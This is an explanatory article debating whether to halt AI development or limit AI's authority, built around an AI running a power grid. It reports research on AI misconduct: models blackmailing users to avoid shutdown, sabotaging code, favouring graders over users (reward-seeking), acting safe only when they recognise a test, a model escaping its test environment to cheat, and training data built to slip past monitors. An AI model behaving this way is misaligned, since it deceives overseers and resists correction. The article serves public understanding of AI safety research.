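# Halting or slowing AI development versus limiting the authority given to AI

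## What do the two sides disagree about?

People who fear that advanced AI could act against humanity disagree about whether the main safeguard should be in how AI is developed or in what it is allowed to control. Some would halt or slow the development of more powerful systems until researchers work out how to make AI reliably pursue what people intend. Others think an AI can do great harm only with the powers people give it. They would keep it from running weapons, power grids or payment systems on its own, and they worry less about how intelligent it becomes. Many people hold parts of both views.

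Suppose a power company is considering letting an AI system run a regional grid. The AI would take over all the work that human operators do today. According to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 panel of grid specialists, operators interpret alarms, weather and prices, weigh forecasts and simulations, and then switch equipment and dispatch power plants. People who want to halt or slow AI development ask whether anyone should have built such a system yet, while people who want to limit AI's authority ask whether it should be allowed to control the equipment and power plants.

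The example goes beyond current practice, but by less than it once did. In 2025 California's grid operator began a pilot of an assistant, built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), that checks requests to take lines and generators out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, promised that its suggestions would stay advisory. Khuhro reports that by 2026 several AI programs were doing this work in live use, going through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers still had the final say. Khuhro's company sells the system and uses both the speed and the human veto as selling points, but the operator's own staff had described the veto in the same way. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is funding AI tools to manage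 grid operations and support operators in real time. Record-keeping lags behind. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### The terms

The company would be buying an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines agents similarly, as software that can make decisions and start actions on its own.

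An agent's *capability* is what it is able to do. Its *authority* is the access and permissions people give it and the decisions they leave to it. An agent that could plan how to restore power to a blacked-out region is highly capable, but it has almost no authority if people only let it send memos to an engineer. A crude program wired to a circuit breaker has little capability but a lot of authority.

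The guidance from CISA and its partners suggests that less capable AI can have more authority in *critical infrastructure*, the systems a society cannot do without, such as electricity, water, payments, communications and hospitals. Small predictive models typically work close to the machinery, and some run on the local controllers, where they balance loads or spot faults. Large language models, which can do far more, typically work on the business side, sometimes with data that staff have exported from the control network. The power company's plan would put the most versatile kind of AI where simple models are used now.

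*Autonomy* is how far an AI system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. It can change while access stays the same. For example, the company might connect the agent to its breakers and have an operator confirm every command, or only the unusual ones. *Human oversight* is any arrangement that lets a person understand, approve, correct or stop what the agent does.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or the research on how to do so. A *misaligned AI* pursues something they did not intend. The company's agent would be misaligned if it were told to keep recorded outage hours as low as possible and learned to relabel outages so that they drop out of the record. Misalignment differs from misuse, such as a saboteur ordering the agent to black out a city, and from accidents, such as a broken sensor leading the agent to overload a line.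 A *hostile AI* is a misaligned AI that acts against people to get what it pursues, whether or not it hates them. The agent would be hostile if it locked the engineers out of their computers to stop them from correcting the record.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that matter. The locked-out engineers would be a sudden and local case. A company can also lose control slowly, even if its AI agent never misbehaves. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skill of running equipment by hand. After an agent has run a grid well for ten years, there may be nobody on staff who could run it without the agent. Definitions differ in how much of this range they cover, so an estimate of how likely loss of control is means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

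### Two causal chains

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the clearest account of the disagreement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, are firmly on one of the sides they describe. One of their figures shows a chain in which AI capability rises, AI systems gain power, and people lose control. Power here means the ability to modify one's environment, so it includes whatever an AI manages to take as well as the authority it is given. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, which leaves them two places to break the chain, the step from capability to power and the step from power to loss of control.

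On the superintelligence view, nobody can reliably stop a highly capable AI from gaining power. (*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work.) As dkalish reads them in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who hold this view treat more capable models as practically the same thing as more powerful ones, so they focus on alignment, which means making sure that a powerful AI does not act against human interests. For example, a power company might refuse to let its AI agent control the grid's switches. The agent could still get access by exploiting a software flaw where the office network connects to the control network, or by persuading a tired engineer to grant it. If such things are likely, the refusal only delays the danger a little, and the safety of the grid depends on what the developer did to align the agent before selling it.

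On the normal technology view, a capable AI system gains power only if people decide to give it power. Before an agent can run a power grid, someone at the company has to sign the contract, connect the agent to the breakers and send the operators home. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at lesser work, so an agent that took its orders too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with a region's grid. They later restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that a long causal chain links gains in capability to effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

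One reply is that a misaligned agent might do well at every lesser job because it is on trial, then change its behaviour once it controls the grid. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and say developers can look for it before and during use. Their opponents doubt that anyone could find it in a system cleverer than its examiners. Much of the disagreement about the figure is about whether such deception can be detected, because trial periods protect the company only if an agent's behaviour on trial predicts its behaviour afterwards.

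The figure also leaves out the option of halting AI development, because Narayanan and Kapoor take rising capability as given. Many people on the other side now want a halt, which would stop the chain at its start.

### Where the two positions come from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the worry about capability in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, Good wrote, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The alignment problem is how to meet that condition. Good nevertheless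 thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued for limiting computers' authority in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's entry on the book, he accepted that AI might be possible but held that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers lack compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, a calculation that a programmer can write down, from choosing, which takes judgment. In an electricity shortage, for example, calculating how many megawatts of demand the grid must drop is deciding, while settling whether a smelter or a suburb loses power is choosing. Unlike safety arguments for limiting authority, Weizenbaum's objection would apply even to an agent that never failed or disobeyed.

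In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to control an AI. Capability control restricts what the AI can do. The EA Forum, a discussion site, lists four methods: boxing (confining the system), incentives, stunting (holding its abilities down) and tripwires (checks that shut it off at signs of danger). The label "capability control" can mislead, since stunting lowers capability while boxing mostly limits authority. Motivation selection tries to influence what the AI wants, for instance by specifying its goals directly, as the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* explains. Bostrom argued that people would need to have either kind of method in place before an AI reached superintelligence, because afterwards it might hold a decisive advantage over them. John Danaher stressed this point in a 2014 commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute.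 If the methods are not ready as superintelligence approaches, there is a strong case for a halt.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was the wrong thing to fear. In Edge's *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he argued that the danger was people giving machines authority far beyond the machines' competence.

The dispute reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, which did not take place, laboratories and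 outside experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the proposed six-month pause did not cover AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. A power company could have connected GPT-4 to its circuit breakers during those six months without breaching the pause. The signatories also asked for new regulators, audits and liability for harm, so they did care about how people use AI, but the pause itself would have limited AI's capability and not the authority people give it. The institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that development can proceed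 safely and strong public support for it.

### The positions people hold

A *halt* means stopping the training of more capable AI, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. If running the grid requires a more capable agent than today's, the power company would have to keep using its current tools. A *slowdown*, which some company leaders call pacing, means capability still rises, but more slowly. The agent would then arrive later, after utilities and their regulators had gained some experience with weaker ones. People who favor limiting authority could let the company buy the best agent on the market, as long as the agent only advises or acts within limits it cannot change. Some people want both kinds of limits. Others want neither, because they think a hostile AI is too unlikely to plan for or expect the benefits of fast development and wide use to outweigh the danger.

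Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the two approaches cannot always be combined. They accept that some measures, such as more transparency, are useful whichever side is right. But confining powerful AI to a few developers, which might contain a superintelligence, would also concentrate the market, and they count concentrated power among the main dangers of ordinary AI. They favour openly available models because these make society more resilient, but such models could also release a superintelligence. The power company would have to choose between depending on two or three licensed suppliers and running a model on its own premises that any attacker can also download. The simplest combination avoids this conflict, because a utility can keep a human in control of its breakers while the largest developers pause training.

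Leading figures from both camps also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as are Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of losing control of AI. Contributing to a joint review of evidence commits nobody to a policy. The two sides' positions are clearer in a public debate of May 2025 between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within about two years. dkalish reports that both wanted developers to be more open about what their models can do, and governments to be better able to handle disruption. They disagreed about who will supervise AI. Kapoor expects monitoring and checking AI to become a lasting part of human work. Lifland expects AI systems to do that better too before long, and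 if he is right, the operator who confirms the agent's commands will soon stop being a meaningful safeguard.

### What the choice turns on

Someone choosing among these positions needs answers to the following questions, most of which are at least partly open to evidence.

1. Would an AI turn against people whatever its job? If so, an agent that only sorts the power company's invoices is a hazard too.
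2. How fast could AI improve? In a *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within months or less, the company would have no time to learn from small mistakes.
3. Does harm depend more on an AI's authority than on its intelligence? A dim controller on the breakers may be more dangerous than a brilliant adviser.
4. Can an AI gain power that nobody gave it? A clear yes would hurt the case for relying on limited authority more than any other finding, because the company's refusal to hand over the switches would no longer settle who holds them.
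5. Where do people limit AI's authority today, and does human oversight work? A reviewer with 500 AI-checked requests to get through may not be reading them closely.
6. Would limits on authority survive competition? The utility next door may let its agent act alone and sell cheaper power.
7. What exactly would a halt or slowdown cover, and who would check? Training a highly capable model takes a great deal of *compute*, the quantity of calculation used to train or run it, and a halt is only a promise unless outsiders can find out who is using how much.
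8. Would a halt or slowdown make AI safer? Researchers might use the time to solve alignment, or less careful developers might use it to catch up.

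## Why might an AI turn against people whatever job it is given?

People who treat an AI's aims as the main problem think that giving it a harmless-looking job offers little protection. An *aim* here means a result that an AI's actions keep steering towards, and implies nothing about feelings. An agent that only sorts a power company's invoices cannot touch the breakers. But if training has left it with an aim nobody intended, these people argue, it has as much reason to gather resources and avoid correction as an agent that controls the breakers. Whether it could get the power to do so is a separate question.

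### From a wrong aim to conflict

Developers train modern AI agents largely by *reinforcement learning* and do not write aims into them. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic *grader* scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more common. This strengthens any computation that leads to high scores, including ones the developers never thought of. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the example of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. Such an AI might keep a room tidy for years even though its rule does not refer to a tidy room.

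Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the starkest version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and understand the training process far better than the systems it produces. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for energy-rich food helped them do so. Their descendants kept the taste but now make sweeteners, such as sucralose, that contain almost no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose by knowing only what natural selection favours, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's aims to be about as far from what its developers rewarded. The comparison leaves out developers' ability to examine a model during training and change what they reward.

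Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rejects the premise that an AI might turn against people in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions and that a superintelligent one would sit and wait for input. He cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and took information from another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a security test. OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. Once the model had what it needed, it finished the task and reported its results, which Kaplan takes as proof that it had no purposes of its own. But the argument about aims does not require an AI to invent its own purposes. A model that breaks into another company to score well on a test is already pursuing something its developers did not intend. Kaplan's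 opponents call this misalignment, though he would call it a bug.

Testing may not reveal a wrong aim, because different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. On ordinary levels, nobody could have told it apart from an agent that was trying to get the coin. Similarly, an invoice agent that aims to keep accurate books and one that aims to produce whatever the auditor approves will keep identical books as long as the auditor is competent and checking.

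A very intelligent AI might understand what people really meant and still not want it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set would also understand the trouble it was causing them. Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that the program might understand the trouble and give it no weight. He relies on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Russell's example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17. The thesis answers Brooks, but it covers only which combinations are possible, and experiments are needed to find out how often training produces a bad one.

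An AI's job may matter little if almost any job would give it the same subgoals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists several subgoals that serve almost any final goal, including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker object that machines will have no such drives unless people build them in. Pinker thinks the fear projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replies that nobody has to build them in, because a machine with any objective will fail at it if someone turns the machine off.

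That answer is convincing for a machine that plans far ahead and cares only about its objective. It is less convincing for an invoice agent that aims only to finish today's batch, because such an agent gains little from continuing to run afterward. How convincing the answer is therefore depends a good deal on how far into the future the AI's trained aim extends. Redwood Research studies how to control misaligned AI. Its paper *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic case as an AI that wants a high reward on its current task and nothing later. The paper argues that several similar aims are about as plausible, or more so, and carry different risks.

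Models have at least acted as if being switched off mattered to them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe 2025 experiments in which models from several companies, placed in staged scenarios, blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. They have since added four other failures by leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. The whistleblower coaching illustrates that a model's unintended aims need not be selfish.

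People who can correct an AI can replace its aim, so an AI that foresees this has a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange preferences would have no lasting use for people, who take up resources and might build a rival, so it would remove them without hating them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* disputes that a wrong aim must lead to conflict, because many unintended aims may take few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants high scores, its developers can give it high scores as long as they see it behaving safely, and it then has less to gain by overpowering them. This approach depends on developers noticing dangerous behaviour, though, and it would not satisfy an AI that wanted as much of something as the world could supply.

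### Models that side with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, measured one wrong aim directly. A model with this aim, which they call *reward-seeking*, acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. A model's behaviour cannot normally reveal this, because a grader is supposed to reward what developers want. To change what the model believed, the researchers trained one copy of it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on the same kind of documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code. The more their styles differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model was judged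 to be.

The team did this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. On average across 14 coding tests, the model leaned more towards the grader as training went on, while its preferences among users, leadership and a made-up European law changed comparatively little.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports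 a similar pattern in a test where refusing to falsify reports to a regulator had bad consequences for the model. In a transcript it includes, the model returned 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data showed that a grader rewarded even numbers.

The method seems to measure what it should. In a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests, it measured a pull towards the grader of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. But the o3 versions had received no safety training, so they were not the model that OpenAI's customers used, and Højmark and colleagues claim the result only for the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also not occur in other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before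 and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, and one failed replication does not show which difference matters.

Højmark and colleagues expect the effect to grow as companies do more of this training, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, unlike a trick that suits only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

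Other researchers are trying to turn such arguments into measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way of calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers could act on the cause of a bad trait and not just on its symptoms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula of this kind, borrowed in spirit from population genetics:

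Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show some behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the average, κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe, and Δθ is how much the behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) rises with each batch of training. The weight of a behaviour that appears in 2% of attempts and scores one point above average rises as much as that of one that appears in 10% and scores a fifth of a point above. So a rare bad behaviour that scores well can spread, even though a check made before reinforcement learning would find almost no sign of it. Developers can also use the formula to reduce bad behaviour. After fitting the constant to a single run, Beam's developers could predict how far a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

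### Bad lessons in clean data

Developers also try to keep bad examples out of the training data. This matters because a model can learn more from them than the narrow behaviour they show. Earlier research found that a model trained to write insecure code can become misaligned in ways unrelated to code. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well screening works. The researchers had Claude produce training examples that would pass a monitor like Anthropic's own but leave a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

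The contest was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor it had to fool, and screening is only one of Anthropic's several defences. The result shows that such data exists and that an AI can find it, but it is weak evidence of how often a developer would train on it by accident.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes how models can become misaligned without an attacker. Models trained on false statements became more misaligned the more they still believed the truth afterwards. The same falsehood caused less misalignment in documents that described a world where it was true than in data that instructed the model to state it. A simple text classifier could distinguish the two sets of data by their wording, but it could not predict which would cause more misalignment. Because the misalignment was broad, ordinary tests could still catch it after training, but this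 safeguard depends on the tests working.

### Evidence that alignment can work

Current models behave better than the argument from aims might suggest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says he thinks most of them are "pretty well aligned" and that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person would be a close call. His worry is about future models.

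The best experimental evidence that researchers can fix alignment failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026. They had AI agents work as alignment researchers on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking and reward hacking, each in a small open model. Five agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip and get a score back. It could then see and improve on what the others had tried.

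The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from being honest in 60% of cases to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by fixing one test and neglecting the others. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability. They also hid one test per failure from the agents and had another AI check the agents' code for cheating.

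For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tests another in long, open-ended scenarios. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in two much larger open models, one with 72 billion parameters.

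Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, as the researchers say, because the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still suggests that a lot of this work could become cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

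The agents worked on a kind of problem that suits them, where a benchmark can show whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems whose answers nobody can easily check, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisor. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the improvements last when a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. o3 learned to side with its grader during that kind of training.

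### When a model recognises the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's, took it to be a test, and wrote its code in the style the user wanted. The researchers picked such transcripts by hand, so the examples show that models do this but not how often.

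Passing a test is evidence that a model is aligned only to the extent that a misaligned model would have failed. Suppose the power company thinks there is a 10% chance that its invoice agent is misaligned. An aligned agent always passes the company's test, and a misaligned agent that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. But suppose a misaligned agent can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time. Then a pass only lowers the chance to about 9.5%, and the company has learned almost nothing. Running the test a thousand times would not help much if the agent recognises it every time.

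GPT-5.5 might have written the same code even if it hadn't suspected a test. But there is some evidence that such suspicion can change a model's behavior. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled experiments in which models learned shortcuts, one of which was to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases a model's ordinary score held steady or rose while the hidden shortcut became more common, so a developer watching the score would have seen nothing wrong. In another of the transcripts from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. Its answer was right, but its reason for giving it would not apply without a grader.

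Researchers have a few ways to get around this. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training, partly because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may treat it as a trap. Others look inside the model. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output in those episodes mentioned grading. When its researchers interfered with the corresponding internal pattern in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell, so the pattern had some influence on what the model did.

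A third approach is to make the tests harder to recognise and the testers better. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that the AI auditors developers now use often run unrealistic investigations and largely fail on models that have been hardened against them. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for hidden behaviours that they had planted in other models. Its score for audit quality reached 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about level with Opus. Their first attempts had gone wrong because they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, and it learned to fabricate them.

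### What would be enough to rely on

The experiments suggest what a developer would have to show before a power company could trust an agent based on its alignment alone. The finished agent, not just a research version, should behave the same whether or not it believes it is being graded, and whoever it believes is grading it. Its good behaviour should survive further training. Auditors who do not know what is wrong with a model should nearly always be able to find aims that a skilled opponent has hidden in it. All these requirements would have to hold for systems more capable than the people and tools examining them. So far, researchers have met parts of them, mostly in small models or on narrow tasks.

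AI also needs to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, Evans finds present alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AI that matches people at most work. One of his examples is a small, undisclosed bias in Claude, which gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. This matters little in a chatbot, but an agent managing a utility's pension fund with the same bias could do real damage before anyone noticed.

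Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that developers can meet such a standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any amount of testing on weaker systems can settle the question, because the decisive test comes when an AI is first able to overpower people, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misaligned systems to fail early and in small ways, which would let engineers learn from their mistakes as they have with other machines. How much they can learn this way depends partly on how quickly AI moves from the weaker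 systems to the dangerous ones.

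## How fast could AI improve, and why does speed matter?

A power company can learn to trust an AI agent gradually. It might have the agent advise operators for a year, then let it switch equipment at one substation, and give it more control only if that goes well. This works if the agent switching equipment is much the same as the one that spent the year advising.

If the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one every few months, the company ends the year with a good record for a system it no longer runs. It could insist on keeping the old version, which would often be sensible for a grid controller. But the old version offers no protection against newer models that other people run, and suppliers do not maintain old models forever. AI companies are in a harder position than utilities because they use their newest models to build the next ones.

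People who rely on limiting AI's authority need a long period in which AI fails in small ways before it can fail in large ones, and people who rely on alignment need that time for research. Those who expect a fast takeoff think neither group will get it, which is a large part of why many of them want to halt AI development, or at least limit its speed.

### A model of AI improving AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had no numbers in it. A simple growth model, borrowed from the economics of research, shows what the argument depends on. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that A doubles when a developer can get the same performance from half the compute. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software. Then

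dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^l

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent l measures how much extra effort helps. If l is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas run out. If b is 1, once the software is twice as good, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.

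While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software means more and better researchers, so R grows along with A. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate of A^(l−b). As the software improves, growth speeds up if l is larger than b, because the gain in research effort outweighs the growing scarcity of ideas, and slows if l is smaller. An explosion therefore requires the ratio l/b to be above 1.

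The table shows what happens if b is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| l | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 21 | 121 months |

With l at 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. Because the times shrink by a fixed proportion, even infinitely many doublings would take only about 46 months in total (6 ÷ (1 − 0.87)). Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the model must fail before then. The practical question is how many doublings happen before it does. Ten would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

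Even the bottom row reaches the same thousandfold gain in ten years, which is fast by ordinary standards. If a fixed number of people did the research instead, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and the tenth alone would take 256 years. AI that can do research could therefore speed up progress enormously even without an explosion.

The ratio also doesn't determine the pace. With l at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but the doublings take about 90 months in total instead of 46. Even someone certain that l/b was above 1 would not know whether the power company had two years or seven.

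The model also leaves out most of the constraints researchers complain about. They test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and an AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for the experiment to finish. If the supply of compute does not grow, R may fall further behind A. Some data can't be collected any faster either, such as data on ten winters of ice storms on a grid. But the model also ignores the chance that AI designs better chips or earns the money to buy more of them, which would make progress faster than the equation implies.

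### Estimates of the ratio

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made the best-known attempt to estimate l/b in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied heavily on work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who had compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the research effort grew. The estimated ratio was somewhat below 1 for chess programs and somewhat above 1 for computer vision. Davidson and Eth concluded that an explosion was plausible. Davidson's central estimate that year was about 1.2, but he thought anything from roughly 0.4 to 3.6 was possible, a range that extends well beyond the table's values at both ends.

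Critics object that these estimates credit researchers with gains that partly came from compute. In the fields studied, research teams usually got more computing power as they grew, so it is hard to infer from this history what would happen if the number of researchers grew far faster than the number of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two effects in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do. Four companies over ten years is not much data, and the answer depended on an assumption about experiments that Whitfill and Wu could not check with it.

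### Reasons to expect gradual change

In a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden, local intelligence explosion. He held that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, spread over many organisations that copy and trade with one another, so a single project improving itself in isolation would have to outpace everyone else combined. Hanson did think machine intelligence might eventually have the whole economy doubling in weeks or months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one system could get far ahead of all the others.

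Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main argument is that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that is already worth a great deal of money. For example, he expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is excellent at it.

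People who expect a fast takeoff often cite humans, whose brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees but who built a civilisation. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build one, so the ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, however, are constantly selecting for useful abilities, so they will probably find these abilities while they are still weak. This seems right for abilities developers are looking for, but it is less reassuring for those nobody is trying to sell, such as skill at deceiving an auditor.

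"Slow" is also a misleading word here. A takeoff would still count as slow on Christiano's definition if the world economy doubled in four years, which is as long as a utility can spend getting permission for a transmission line. The world economy has never doubled that fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue in Part I of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that however fast AI methods improve, building products with them and putting those products to use are slow. They surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They attribute the delay largely to safety concerns. For example, the health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In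 hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

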